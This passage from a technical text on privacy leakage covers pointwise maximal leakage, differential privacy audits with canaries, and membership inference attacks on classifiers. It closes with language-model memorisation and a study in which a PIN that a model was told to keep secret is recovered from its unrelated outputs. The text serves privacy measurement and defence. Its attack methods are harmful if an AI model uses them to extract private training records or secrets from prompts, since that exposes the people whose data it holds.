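The combined capacity of several answers is therefore at most the product of their capacities, and their combined leakage in bits is at most the sum of their leakages. The values of ε also add up, because the probability ratio for a pair of answers is the product of the ratios for each answer. A thousand labels at γ = 0.1 could leak up to 144 bits about one record, and ε would be 200. If the teachers agreed as strongly on every scan as in the last row of the table, the labels could leak at most 1.5 bits.

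For a secret with few possible values, adding up leakages soon gives a useless limit. Membership can leak at most 1 bit, and the sum passes that at the seventh answer. The total ε after seven answers is 1.4, which still limits an attacker who starts with even odds to being right 80% of the time. Adding up the values of ε and converting the total to a leakage is better in such cases.

*Information Leakage Envelopes* (Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi, 2026) notes that an allowance δ permits *advanced composition*, a way of counting in which the total ε grows more slowly as answers accumulate. Evidence from different answers partly cancels out, so the total usually stays well below the sum of the worst cases. For 1,000 answers with ε = 0.01 each, simple addition gives ε = 10, while the standard formula for advanced composition gives about 1.6 with δ = 10^−5.

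Once the student has learned from a fixed number of labels, users can query it any number of times without adding to the leakage, because its replies are post-processing of those labels. Saeidian and colleagues also suggest refusing to label scans on which the teachers disagree, since those labels leak most and are the least reliable. The decision to refuse depends on the votes, so it needs noise too.

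### What an average hides

A program that publishes one record picked at random always exposes somebody, but on average it leaks little about each person (as discussed in the section on noisy queries). If it holds the yes-or-no diagnoses of a million people and publishes one person's name and diagnosis, the leakage about any one person is at most 0.0000014 bits. This figure correctly reflects each person's one-in-a-million risk before publication, but the person who is picked has their diagnosis fully revealed.

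Leakage does reveal the problem when the records are detailed. If each record were 100 random bits instead of one diagnosis, the chance of guessing a person's whole record would rise from 2^−100 to about one in a million, a leakage of 80 bits. The average hides the exposure only when the attacker already had a fair chance of guessing the secret.

*Pointwise maximal leakage* (PML) scores each output separately. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, define the PML of output y as the logarithm of the attacker's expected gain after seeing y divided by the expected gain beforehand, maximised over all non-negative gain functions. They prove that it has a simple formula:

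PML(y) = log max_x [ Pr(x | y) / π_x ] = log max_x [ C_xy / Pr(y) ].

PML is thus the logarithm of the largest factor by which the output raises the probability of any secret. This maximum is reached when a correct guess has a gain equal to the reciprocal of the secret's probability. Every guess then has an expected gain of 1 before the attacker sees the output, and the best guess has an expected gain of max_x Pr(x | y)/π_x afterwards. The result is the same if the attacker instead guesses another quantity related to the secret, as in the work of Issa and colleagues.

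In the publishing example, with both diagnoses equally likely, the PML about the named person is 1 bit, the most a secret with two equally likely values can leak. It is zero for everyone else. The Bayes capacity is the average of the factors, weighted by how often each output occurs: 2 · 10^−6 + 1 · (1 − 10^−6) = 1.000001.

Saeidian and colleagues compare two channels with three equally likely secrets. In the first, secret 1 always produces output A, secret 2 produces A or B with equal probability, and secret 3 produces B or C with equal probability. In the second, each secret produces its own output with probability 2/3 and each of the other two outputs with probability 1/6. Both channels have a capacity of 2, or 1 bit on a log scale.

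| Channel and output | How often it occurs | Probability of the likeliest secret afterwards | PML |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, A | 1/2 | 67% | 1 bit |
| First, B | 1/3 | 50% | 0.585 bits |
| First, C | 1/6 | 100% | 1.585 bits |
| Second, any output | 1/3 each | 67% | 1 bit |

Output C identifies the secret with certainty, which no output of the second channel does. Saeidian and colleagues argue that a designer should be able to decide case by case whether such an output is acceptable, and that it may be unacceptable in healthcare.

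### Allowing a few bad outputs

The strictest guarantee, *ε-PML*, limits the leakage of every output to ε, measured in natural logarithms like the ε of differential privacy. A designer may want to allow rare exceptions. *Probabilistic PML* requires only that the leakage exceed ε with probability at most δ. This version looks easier to explain than the δ in differential privacy, but further processing of the output can break it. Saeidian and colleagues noticed this in 2022, and in May 2026 Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi illustrated it with four equally likely secrets:

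| Secret | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Outputs 1 and 2 each occur 5% of the time and identify the secret, raising its probability fourfold. Outputs 3 and 4 each occur 45% of the time and raise a secret's probability by a factor of at most 0.5/0.45 = 10/9. The channel therefore satisfies the guarantee with ε = log(10/9) and δ = 0.1.

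Now suppose someone merges output 1 with output 3, and output 2 with output 4. Each merged output occurs half the time. The first has probability 0.6 under secret D and the second has the same probability under secret C, so either one raises a secret's probability by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 6/5. This is more than 10/9, so the leakage now exceeds the limit every time instead of 10% of the time.

Merging creates no information, and it lowers the Bayes capacity from 1.4 to 1.2 and the largest factor from 4 to 1.2. But it also spreads the evidence from the rare outputs over the common ones, and the guarantee depends on how many outputs exceed the limit, not by how much. A hospital that relied on the original guarantee could therefore lose it by rounding the results in a table.

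The *PML envelope* addresses this problem. It is the smallest limit that the leakage exceeds with probability at most δ after any post-processing. It is hard to compute exactly in general, but it can be bounded using the Bayes capacity. A simple bound follows because the capacity is an average of factors that are never below 1. If the capacity is K, the chance of an output that raises some secret's probability by a factor of more than t is at most (K − 1)/(t − 1). Post-processing cannot raise K, so the bound still holds afterward. In the publishing example, the chance that the output raises the probability of either diagnosis for a given person by more than 10% is at most one in 100,000. Limiting average leakage therefore limits how often any one person suffers a large leak, but it can't prevent one among a million people.

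The same paper shows that under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, an output can shift the odds between two neighbouring datasets by more than a factor of e^ε with probability greater than δ, though many people take δ to be the maximum. The definition does ensure that the shift exceeds e^(2ε) with probability at most δ/(1 − e^(−ε)). For ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5, this is at most a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of a shift by more than a factor of 7.4. The definition became standard largely because its guarantee still holds after post-processing.

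### One prior or every prior

PML depends on the prior as well as the channel. With randomised response on a yes-or-no question at ε = 1, a reported "yes" raises the probability that the true answer is "yes" by a factor of 1.46 if both answers are equally likely beforehand. As in the tuberculosis example, the factor approaches e^ε = 2.72 when a true "yes" is very rare.

A channel satisfies ε-local differential privacy exactly when it satisfies ε-PML for every prior, however lopsided. In *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions*, Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2026) credit this theorem to Issa and colleagues. The max-case capacity result in the section on randomised labels expresses the same fact.

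For a central database, the theorem holds only if the records are independent. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2023) proves that ε-differential privacy is equivalent to limiting the PML about each record to ε for every prior that meets this condition.

### Correlated records

Kifer and Machanavajjhala give the example of a patient, Bob, whose sensitive attribute has a value between 1 and k. The data are so strongly correlated that if Bob's value is j, the database contains j × 10,000 cancer patients. A hospital publishes the number of cancer patients with Laplace noise that satisfies differential privacy at ε = 0.1. The noise is typically about 10, so anyone can divide the published number by 10,000 and round the result to get Bob's value.

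In *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund (2025) prove a general version of such examples. However small ε is, they can construct a database, a method that satisfies ε-differential privacy, and an output that leaks almost as much about one record as publishing the record would.

In this construction, every record is 0 or 1, and the first is 0 with probability α, which is less than one half. With probability η, the other n records are copies of the first. Otherwise, they take one of the remaining patterns, all equally likely. The program adds Laplace noise to the share of 1s and publishes the result. A result of zero or below is strong evidence that all the records, including the first, are 0. As n grows, the PML of this result approaches log(1/α), which is what it would be if the program published the first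 record itself and that record was 0.

With ε = 0.1, α = 0.1, η = 1/2 and only 100 other records, a result of zero or below raises the probability that the first record is 0 from 10% to 94%. If the records were independent, no result could raise it above about 11%. The protection fails because a change in the first record tends to change all the others, and group privacy allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of up to e^(10.1), about 24,000, when 101 records change.

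The paper acknowledges that such strong correlation may seem pathological, but shows that the theorem still holds if η shrinks in proportion to 1/n or any fixed power of 1/n. The most revealing output then becomes rarer. It occurs in 2.7% of runs in the example with η = 1/2, but would occur in about one in 20,000 runs if η were 1/1,000 and there were 1,000 other records. The theorem concerns the most revealing output, so it does not show that weak correlation often exposes people.

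Defenders of differential privacy reply that it is meant to limit the effect of a person's own participation, not to prevent every inference. If Bob withdrew his record, the number of cancer patients would change by at most one, and the published figure would reveal his value just as clearly. Tschantz and colleagues argued in 2020 for treating differential privacy as a causal property, under which an inference counts as a breach only if including the person's data caused it.

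Dwork and Naor proved, under certain assumptions, that no useful data release can prevent disclosure to attackers with arbitrary side information. In their example, an attacker knows that the broadcaster Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Publishing the average height of those women reveals Gross's height to the attacker, even though her record was never in the data.

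Saeidian and colleagues accept that useful releases must disclose something, but they differ from differential privacy on what may be disclosed. Differential privacy protects the records of people in the dataset and allows inferences about people outside it, whereas PML protects what is particular to the dataset and allows disclosure of facts about the population. Under ε-PML, no output can make an attacker certain of a feature unless one of its values already had a probability of at least e^(−ε), or 37% for ε = 1. A national average height calculated from many people is nearly predictable from the distribution of heights, so publishing it discloses little under PML. The number of cancer patients in Bob's database is not predictable, so publishing it exposes him by PML's standard.

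The right standard depends partly on whose records are correlated. If one patient contributed 50 scans to a training set, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 per scan allows the patient's scans together to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^5, or about 148. A developer can fix this by defining neighbouring datasets so that all of a patient's scans count as one record. If the correlated records belong to Bob's neighbours or relatives, the differential privacy guarantee does not cover what those records reveal about him, and a hospital that wants to prevent such inferences has to make assumptions about the correlation.

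### Assuming that no value is rare

If differential privacy is demanding because of very lopsided priors, excluding them should allow less noise. In this line of work, the prior is the distribution that actually produced the records, which may differ from the attacker's beliefs.

For a table of counts, such as the number of patients with each diagnosis, Saeidian and colleagues assume that the records are independent and that each patient has every diagnosis with probability at least α. If the Laplace noise satisfies ε-differential privacy, the PML about any record is at most

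ε − log(1 − α + α e^ε).

With ε = 1 and α = 0.1, this is 0.84, so a developer who needs only 1-PML can use noise about 17% smaller than differential privacy requires. In simulations with 1,000 records spread evenly over the categories, tables with this smaller noise were always closer to the truth than tables that satisfied differential privacy at the same numerical level. The gain is small when there are many categories, because α cannot exceed one divided by their number.

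Zhao, Saeidian and Oechtering (2026) extend the analysis to weighted sums of counts in *Context-aware Privacy Bounds for Linear Queries*. Their limit converges to the ordinary ε as α approaches zero. They also point out that an ε of at least log(1/α), which is 2.3 when α = 0.1, adds no protection as measured by PML, because publishing the data without noise leaks no more than that. The noise their method requires falls to zero as the permitted leakage approaches this value. But a developer who accepts a PML of 2.3 under this assumption also accepts that an output may reveal someone's diagnosis outright.

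At lower levels, the assumption can make noise unnecessary because the exact output already reveals little enough. Suppose a record has ten possible values, each at least 8% likely, and a program reports only which of two fixed groups of five the value belongs to. Each group has a probability of at least 40%, so the report multiplies the probability of any value by at most 2.5, a PML of 0.92. The program is deterministic and has no finite ε. Grosse and colleagues prove that, for testing hypotheses and estimating averages, private methods can need about as much data as non-private ones when every value is likely enough.

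The same assumption gives finite limits for other channels that fail differential privacy, such as the one in the section on noisy queries that never returns the true secret's answer. If each of its 100 secrets is at least 0.5% likely, an answer can raise the probability of any secret by a factor of at most 2.02.

### When the assumed prior is wrong

Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions*, calculate how much the leakage can grow if the true prior differs from the assumed one. Let d be the sum of the absolute differences between the two priors over all values. A method that satisfies ε-PML under the assumed prior then has a leakage under the true one of at most

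ε + log [ 1 / (1 − e^ε d/2) ],

as long as d is below 2e^(−ε). For ε = 1, a distance of 0.1 raises the limit to 1.15 and a distance of 0.4 raises it to 1.78. At a distance of 0.74 the formula gives no limit at all. A larger ε makes the guarantee more sensitive to such mistakes, because e^ε multiplies the distance.

A developer can estimate the prior from a sample, such as public medical data. If there are ten possible values, none very rare, and the method satisfies 1-PML under the estimated prior, the paper's bound implies that about 7,500 independent records are enough to keep the true leakage below 1.1, with a failure probability of 10^−5. Failure here means that the sample was misleading, in which case every later output may leak more than the developer intended. The calculation also assumes that the sample comes from the same population as the private records, which may not be true of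 data from another hospital.

If the records are independent, a finite ε limits the damage from a wrong prior. The table of diagnoses with 17% less noise still satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1.21, so even a patient with an extremely rare diagnosis faces a PML of at most 1.21 instead of the intended 1. The report that divides ten values into two groups has no such limit. If one group actually had a probability of one in a thousand, naming it would make each of its values a thousand times as likely as before.

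## Estimating leakage when only a model's outputs can be seen

The calculations so far assume a known channel, such as a noise distribution or a table of probabilities. For an ordinary classifier behind a query interface, nobody can write the channel down, because each row averages over every possible training run. But a tester who has the training program can draw samples from the rows. To test one patient's record, the tester tosses a coin, trains a model with the record on heads or without it on tails, sends the model a fixed set of queries, and notes the answers alongside the result of the toss. Each repetition with fresh random choices gives one labelled example. Querying a single model many times can't replace retraining, because all its answers come from one training run.

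If the tester keeps the other records fixed, the result applies to an attacker who knows them. If the tester redraws them for every run, it applies to an attacker who knows only the population they come from.

### Learning the best guess

The simplest way to use the examples is to count how often each answer came from models trained with the record and from models trained without it, then guess the more frequent source for each answer. This works when there are few possible answers. But a classifier that returns confidence scores to six decimal places may never give the same answer twice, and the counts provide no basis for guessing the source of an answer the tester has not seen.

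*F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) treats the problem as an ordinary machine learning task of predicting the secret from the output. The posterior vulnerability is the success rate of the best possible predictor, so the success rate of any learning method that approaches this predictor estimates the vulnerability. The paper's tool, also called F-BLEAU, sets aside a quarter of the examples. For each held-out output, it finds the k most similar outputs among the remaining examples and guesses the most common secret among them. The share of correct guesses is the estimate.

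Stone proved in 1977 that this method converges to the true vulnerability if k grows without limit as the number of examples n increases, while k/n shrinks to zero. Increasing k makes the vote more reliable, while shrinking k/n keeps the examples that vote close to the output in question. F-BLEAU sets k to the natural logarithm of n, or about 9 for 10,000 examples. It also tries k = 1 and plain counting.

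Using the similarity between outputs can greatly reduce the number of examples needed to estimate leakage. In one simulation with 100 secrets, 10,000 possible outputs and geometric noise, counting needed 35,016 examples to converge, while the single nearest neighbour method needed 333. In a test on locations blurred with noise, the true min-entropy leakage was 1.99 bits. F-BLEAU estimated 1.86 bits, and leakiEst, an older tool based on counting, estimated 2.59. Counting can overstate leakage because an output that appears only once in the data seems to identify its secret with certainty, an error that using held-out examples avoids.

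For a trained model, every example requires a training run. In the case of the classifier with a hidden seed from the second section, the true chance of guessing membership is 55%. Distinguishing a score of 55% from coin tossing at 95% confidence takes at least 270 held-out models, and measuring the chance to within one percentage point takes about 9,500.

### Why no number of examples is always enough

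Suppose a model has a million equally likely answers, half of which occur only with the patient's record and half only without it, in no regular pattern. Anyone who knows which answers are which can tell from one answer whether the record was used in training, so the vulnerability is 100%. After 1,000 training runs, the tester has seen at most a thousandth of the answers, and so guesses correctly about 50.05% of the time.

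No learning method solves this problem in general. According to the *No Free Lunch theorem*, all learning methods, including random guessing, have the same average error on outputs absent from their examples when every possible channel is weighted equally. A method that converges quickly on some channels must therefore be slow on others. Cherubin and colleagues built a channel on which similarity is misleading because neighbouring outputs always come from opposite secrets. The nearest-neighbour method needed 29,863 examples on this channel, while counting needed 22,908. They recommend running several methods and choosing the one that converges fastest. The tester should then score the chosen method on fresh examples, because the best of several scores is partly due to luck.

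F-BLEAU gives no confidence interval for the posterior vulnerability, but a lower confidence bound is easy to get, because the true success rate of any fixed guessing rule cannot exceed the vulnerability. If a rule is right in 600 of 1,000 held-out runs, the vulnerability is at least 60%, up to sampling error. Every attack gives only a lower bound on leakage, so a failed attack does not show that the model is safe, since a better rule might succeed.

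Even the lower bound requires enough data. Cherubin and colleagues applied F-BLEAU to the response times of electronic passports, which had once let an eavesdropper recognise a passport. After the times were padded to fix this, leakiEst found no evidence of leakage in two of four cases, while F-BLEAU's guesses in those two cases were correct 51% and 54% of the time. They take this as proof that attacks with those success rates exist. But with about 1,000 examples, the standard error is roughly 1.6 percentage points, so the 51% could easily be due to chance.

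### Attackers with other goals

*Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (Romanelli and Palamidessi, 2020) extends the method to gain functions. Suppose that naming a patient's exact diagnosis is worth 5 to the attacker and naming a related one is worth 1. For every example with that diagnosis, the tester makes five copies of the output labelled with the exact diagnosis and one copy labelled with each related one. An ordinary classifier trained on these copies learns to pick the most common label for each output. That label is the guess w that maximizes Σ_x π_x C_xy g(w, x), and therefore the expected gain. The tester then scores the classifier's guesses on held-out examples with the original gain function.

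The vulnerability under the gain function equals the ordinary vulnerability of the copied data times a constant, Σ_w Σ_x π_x g(w, x). In one experiment, the attacker could name two of ten equally likely secrets. Each secret belongs to nine pairs, so the constant is 9. The true vulnerability under the gain function was 0.892, so even the best possible classifier for the copied data would be right only 9.9% of the time. The learned estimates were far more accurate than counting with 10,000 to 50,000 examples and 16,000 possible outputs.

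Large gains produce very large datasets. A tester who controls the inputs can instead draw secrets in proportion to their gains, which keeps the dataset small but usually gives a slightly less accurate estimate. Neither method accounts for an output too rare to appear in the sample. Romanelli and Palamidessi give the example of a password checker that reports only success or failure. A success almost never occurs in the sample, so the estimated vulnerability is zero. This estimate is nearly correct for an attacker who values all passwords equally, but may be badly wrong for one who gains enormously from a success.

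### Turning an attack into a lower bound on ε

A *privacy audit* uses the same coin tosses and training runs to test a claim of differential privacy. *UniAud* (2025) points out that a programming mistake in the batch sampling, clipping or noise can expose records more than the stated ε allows. The auditor adds a canary, an artificial record, to the training data in about half the runs. In the usual procedure, described in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), the auditor then scores each model for signs of the canary, chooses a threshold, counts the errors, and converts the error rates into a value of ε.

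The conversion follows from the definition. If an attack has true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR, (ε, δ)-differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and therefore

ε ≥ ln [ (TPR − δ) / FPR ].

The same argument applies to "non-member" answers. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) accounts for sampling error in the bound by replacing the rate in the numerator with its lower confidence limit and the rate in the denominator with its upper one. Suppose an auditor runs the 60%/10% membership test on 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and gets exactly those rates. At 95% confidence, the true positive rate is at least 56.9% and the false positive rate is at most 12.0%, so ε is at least 1.55. The observed rates alone would give a bound of 1.79. The audit would therefore refute a developer's claim that ε = 1.

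The number of runs limits what an audit can prove. Even if the attack made no mistakes in those 2,000 runs, the false positive rate could still be as high as 0.37%, and the audit would show only that ε is at least 5.6. Testing several canaries and reporting the worst result lowers this bound, because the auditor has to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among more confidence limits. With 20 limits, as for the five canaries per attack in *Canaries in the Bank*, the same number of runs per canary could show at best that ε is at least about 5.1.

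The choice of canary also affects the leakage estimate. *Beyond Membership* (2025) trained the last layer of an image classifier 2,500 times per audit. Canaries that directly specified a gradient worked under almost all training settings, but those that resembled ordinary pictures became less effective with a higher clipping limit or more training steps. Audits that used ordinary-looking pictures could therefore understate the leakage.

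### Many canaries in one run

Training a large model thousands of times is infeasible. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) toss a separate coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it in the training data, train once, and score all the canaries. The auditor guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the training data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and may skip the uncertain ones.

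The guesses all concern one model, so they are not independent, and *PrivacyGuard* (2025) warns that this breaks an assumption behind ordinary confidence intervals. Under pure differential privacy, a confidence bound can be computed without assuming independence, because the one-person limit from the section on noisy queries holds for each canary even if the auditor already knows the coin tosses for all the others. Each guess is therefore right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 73% at ε = 1, whatever the results of the other guesses. If an auditor gets 800 of 1,000 guesses right, then ε is at least about 1.25, at 95% confidence.

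Another design sorts the canaries into groups of K and trains on one from each group. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) reports that the design's inventors found it gives better estimates. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) uses the scores directly instead of reducing each to a yes or no. It gets tighter bounds by assuming that the scores are approximately Gaussian, so the bounds depend on that assumption.

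Single-run audits cannot detect some violations of differential privacy. A program that publishes one training record picked at random has no finite ε, but one run exposes at most one canary. The auditor can be certain about that canary and abstain on the others, but one correct guess could equally be luck, so the calculated lower bound on ε is zero. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats the coin tosses that decide which canaries are included as bits sent through a noisy channel, and works out when one run can carry enough of them. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) identifies the main obstacle as interference, in which the effects of different canaries on the model obscure one another. *UniAud* reports that single-run audits are much looser when the auditor sees only the finished model's outputs than when the auditor has access to the training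 steps.

*Detectability without Interference* (2026) scores canaries by the model's loss on them. It leaves out stronger attacks that need shadow models, because training those models would require the extra computation that a single run avoids.

### Outputs too rare to observe

An output with probability 10^−5 does not appear in n independent training runs with probability (1 − 10^−5)^n. This probability falls to 5% when n reaches ln 20 / 10^−5, or about 300,000. If each run takes one minute, one machine would need 208 days to have a 95% chance of producing the output at least once.

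Suppose the output occurs only when the training data include the patient's record. The min-entropy leakage is almost zero but ε is infinite, as with the rare output in the section on noisy queries. A tester who never sees the output estimates both as zero, which is close to the true leakage but infinitely below the true ε.

Seeing the output once would not be enough either. The auditor also has to show that the output is rarer without the record, and failing to see it in 300,000 runs without the record shows only that its probability there is probably below 10^−5. To prove from this output alone that ε is at least 1, an auditor would need to see it about 18 times with the record and never without it, which takes about 1.8 million runs on each dataset. This problem does not arise if the guarantee allows δ = 10^−5.

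Chatzikokolakis and colleagues point out that consistent methods exist for estimating the Bayes capacity and Bayes security from outputs, but not for estimating ε. A violation of a claimed ε may be too rare to appear in the tester's runs, however many there are. Missing one rare output changes the estimated vulnerability by at most that output's probability, but missing very many of them can still cause a serious error, as with the model that had a million possible answers.

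### The best attacker and the generalisation gap

In *Bounding Information Leakage in Machine Learning*, Del Grosso, Pichler and colleagues (2021) study an attacker who knows the data distribution and the training algorithm, sees the weights, and guesses the most probable value of the secret. This attacker's success rate is the posterior vulnerability, which every real attack underestimates. By post-processing, it is also an upper bound on the success rate of any attack through a query interface. Del Grosso and colleagues could calculate it for linear regression with 20 features, but not for neural networks.

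They do prove a lower bound that a developer can measure. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between a model's average loss on new records and on its training records. If the loss never exceeds L in absolute value and membership has even odds, some attacker succeeds with probability at least

1/2 + |gap| / (4L).

This is because the average losses of members and non-members can differ only as far as the distributions of those losses do. If the squared error is at most 2, an average loss of 0.1 on training records and 0.5 on others guarantees an attack that is right 55% of the time. Because squared error is never negative, the same argument doubles the improvement over random guessing, which raises the figure to 60%.

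A small gap between a model's loss on training records and its loss on other records does not guarantee low leakage. Del Grosso and colleagues construct a model that gives the exact answer for every training record and is off by a tiny amount on all others. The gap can be as small as the designer likes, yet an attacker can identify the training records by checking whether the loss is exactly zero. Since the gap cannot provide an upper limit on the attacker's success, they derive one from the mutual information between the model's weights and membership. If the weights contain 0.1 bits of information about membership, an attacker who starts with even odds can be right at most 68% of the time. This mutual information is also hard to calculate for a real network.

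In their experiments, an attack based on the model's confidence did slightly worse than coin tossing against handwritten-digit classifiers with large training sets. The best possible attacker never does worse than coin tossing, so this attack was clearly weak.

Del Grosso and colleagues also trained networks on digits written by 44 people, with the writer's identity as one of the inputs, and tried to recover that identity. Guessing is right 2.3% of the time, and with 100 training records the best attack did about 25 percentage points better. With 8,000 records, membership attacks were close to chance, but the attacker still named the writer about twice as often as by guessing. They report these attacks only on training records, so some of the success may reflect what the model had learned about each person's handwriting in general.

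### Stronger attacks and cheaper estimates

The leading membership attack, the *Likelihood Ratio Attack* (LiRA), fits one bell curve to the losses of shadow models trained with the target record and another to the losses of those trained without it. It then checks which curve better explains the loss of the model under attack. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* proposes a simpler rule called BASE:

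odds of membership = prior odds × e^(−loss of the target model) / average of e^(−loss) over the shadow models.

With the usual loss for classifiers, e^(−loss) is the probability that a model assigns to the correct label. If the target model assigns the right diagnosis a probability of 0.9 and the shadow models average 0.6, the odds that the record was in the training data rise by a factor of 1.5. A 50% chance becomes 60%, and a 1% chance becomes 1.5%. BASE matched or beat LiRA with less computation. The paper also proves that RMIA, another attack that compares the target record with many others, is equivalent to BASE at one of its settings.

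The rule builds on work by Sablayrolles and colleagues. Del Grosso and colleagues note that this work assumes a particular form for the distribution of the weights given the training data. Real training may not follow that form, so a better attack on a real network may exist.

In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) try to predict LiRA's success without training any shadow models. They use only the target model's losses on its training and test records, so the method suits developers more than outsiders. Image classifiers have high losses on some unfamiliar records but on few training records, largely because they have memorised training records they would otherwise have got wrong. LiRA identifies these memorised records most easily. A simple loss threshold can rule out some non-members while hardly ever ruling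 out a member, and the share of non-members it rules out therefore indicates how many members LiRA can find.

Dodd and colleagues tested this on ten kinds of image classifier and four datasets, with 64 shadow models for each LiRA attack. The estimate predicted LiRA's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. For five language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, where memorisation changes the losses less, they instead used the loss's overall ability to separate members from non-members, and the typical error was 1.8 points.

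These errors are small enough for ranking models by leakage but too large for certifying that a model does not leak. A true positive rate of 3.6% at a false positive rate of 0.1% gives a ratio of 36, which requires an ε of at least about 3.6 under pure differential privacy. An estimate near zero therefore cannot distinguish a model that leaks nothing from one that lets an attacker identify some members with high confidence. The estimate is also a prediction about one attack, so it is not a lower bound on leakage, as the measured result of an attack would be.

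*Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) predicts leakage from a model's weights alone, without any data. Preen and Smith trained simple networks of 11 shapes on small photographs and on a table of 58,310 records, and attacked them with LiRA using 64 shadow models. One of their measures is the *stable rank* of a layer, the sum of the squares of all its weights divided by the square of its largest singular value. It is high when no single pattern dominates the layer. Networks with a higher stable rank were more vulnerable overall, and stable rank was more strongly associated with vulnerability than the generalisation gap was. Preen and Smith suggest such measures for secure research facilities that have to screen many models before release. In their earlier work on decision trees, most of the models that similar measures flagged were vulnerable, but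 the measures missed many vulnerable models.

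## A language model that repeats its training text

A language model can return a training record itself, whereas the classifiers in the previous section return only labels or scores. It writes text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and usually drawing one at random. The probability that it continues a given opening, or *prompt*, with a given passage is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens. Anyone with the model's weights can calculate this probability without generating any text.

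Calculating min-entropy leakage also requires knowing the chance of guessing the passage without the model. Nobody knows that chance for most text, but a tester who plants random numbers in the training data knows the exact chance of guessing them.

### Planted numbers and the exposure score

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. They had drawn the nine digits at random, so all billion possible numbers were equally likely beforehand. They then sorted the billion versions of the sentence by the probability the model gave them, and the planted version came first. Their score for this is *exposure*:

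exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank,

where |R| is the number of candidates and the rank is the planted number's place in the sorted list. First place among a billion is an exposure of 29.9 bits. A number that the model has not memorised lands anywhere in the list, which gives a median exposure of 1.

The formula compares two counts of guesses. Without the model, an attacker needs about |R|/2 guesses on average to find the planted number. With it, the attacker can work down the sorted list and needs as many guesses as the number's rank. Exposure is the logarithm of the ratio of the first count to the second, plus one bit that Carlini and colleagues add to simplify the formula. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies exposure to codes hidden in the data for *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset.

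Min-entropy leakage counts only the first guess. If an attacker always names the top candidate, the chance of success is the share q of planted numbers that rank first, and the leakage is at least log₂(q |R|). The two scores can order models differently, as these two invented cases with a billion candidates show:

| Ranks of the planted numbers | Average exposure | First guess right | Leakage to this attacker |
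|---|---|---|---|
| Half rank first, the rest fall at random | 15.7 bits | 50% | 28.9 bits |
| Every rank from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely | 21.4 bits | 0.1% | 19.9 bits |

The second model looks worse by average exposure, although an attacker with one guess almost always fails against it. An attacker who can try a thousand numbers always succeeds against the second model but only half the time against the first. Similarly, the average number of guesses ranked Smith's two programs wrongly for an attacker with one guess.

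A single planted number can give a useful lower bound on leakage, because leakage depends on the logarithm of the success probability q. One success in one trial shows, at 95% confidence, only that q is at least 5%. With a billion candidates, that still implies at least 25.6 bits of leakage, provided that the researchers did not pick the example because it succeeded.

Low exposure is harder to interpret. Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, a Google tool that suggests how to finish a sentence, which Google had trained on the emails of millions of users. A random phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. Exposure measures rank, so the phrase was in the top thousandth of the list of possible phrases, which does not make it 1,000 times more likely than another random phrase, as the paper describes it. If the phrase consisted of three random words from a vocabulary of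 20,000, about 8 billion others would still rank above it. In a small translation model, four copies of a planted number were enough to rank it first.

### A PIN in the prompt

Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, also chose their secrets at random, but put them in the prompt, so the secrets are not training records. They wrote a four-digit PIN into the instructions for Qwen3-8B, a language model with public weights, told the model not to reveal the PIN, and asked for ten random even numbers. They threw away every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit.

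The PIN still shifts the probabilities of the other numbers slightly. The attacker in this study has the model's weights and knows the wording of the instructions. The attacker inserts each candidate PIN into the instructions, calculates how probable the observed lists would have been, and names the candidate with the highest score. Apart from an adjustment for the length of each list, this is the first section's best-guess rule for equally likely secrets.

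With about 20 lists for each PIN, the attack named 24 of 50 PINs correctly out of 10,000 candidates. The chance of a right guess therefore rose from 0.0001 to 0.48:

leakage ≈ log₂(0.48 / 0.0001) = log₂ 4,800 ≈ 12.2 bits,

out of a possible 13.3. Fifty PINs are a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 35% to 61%. In bits that is only the range from 11.8 to 12.6. The best possible attack may do better than this one, which scored at most about 320 candidates per PIN and in four cases left out the right one.

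Gain functions cover an attacker with more guesses:

| Guesses allowed | Success without the lists | Success with the lists | Ratio | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 48% | 4,800 | 12.2 bits |
| 5 | 0.05% | 72% | 1,440 | 10.5 bits |
| 10 | 0.1% | 84% | 840 | 9.7 bits |

The attacker with ten guesses succeeds most often but has the smallest leakage, because ten blind guesses are already ten times as likely to succeed as one.

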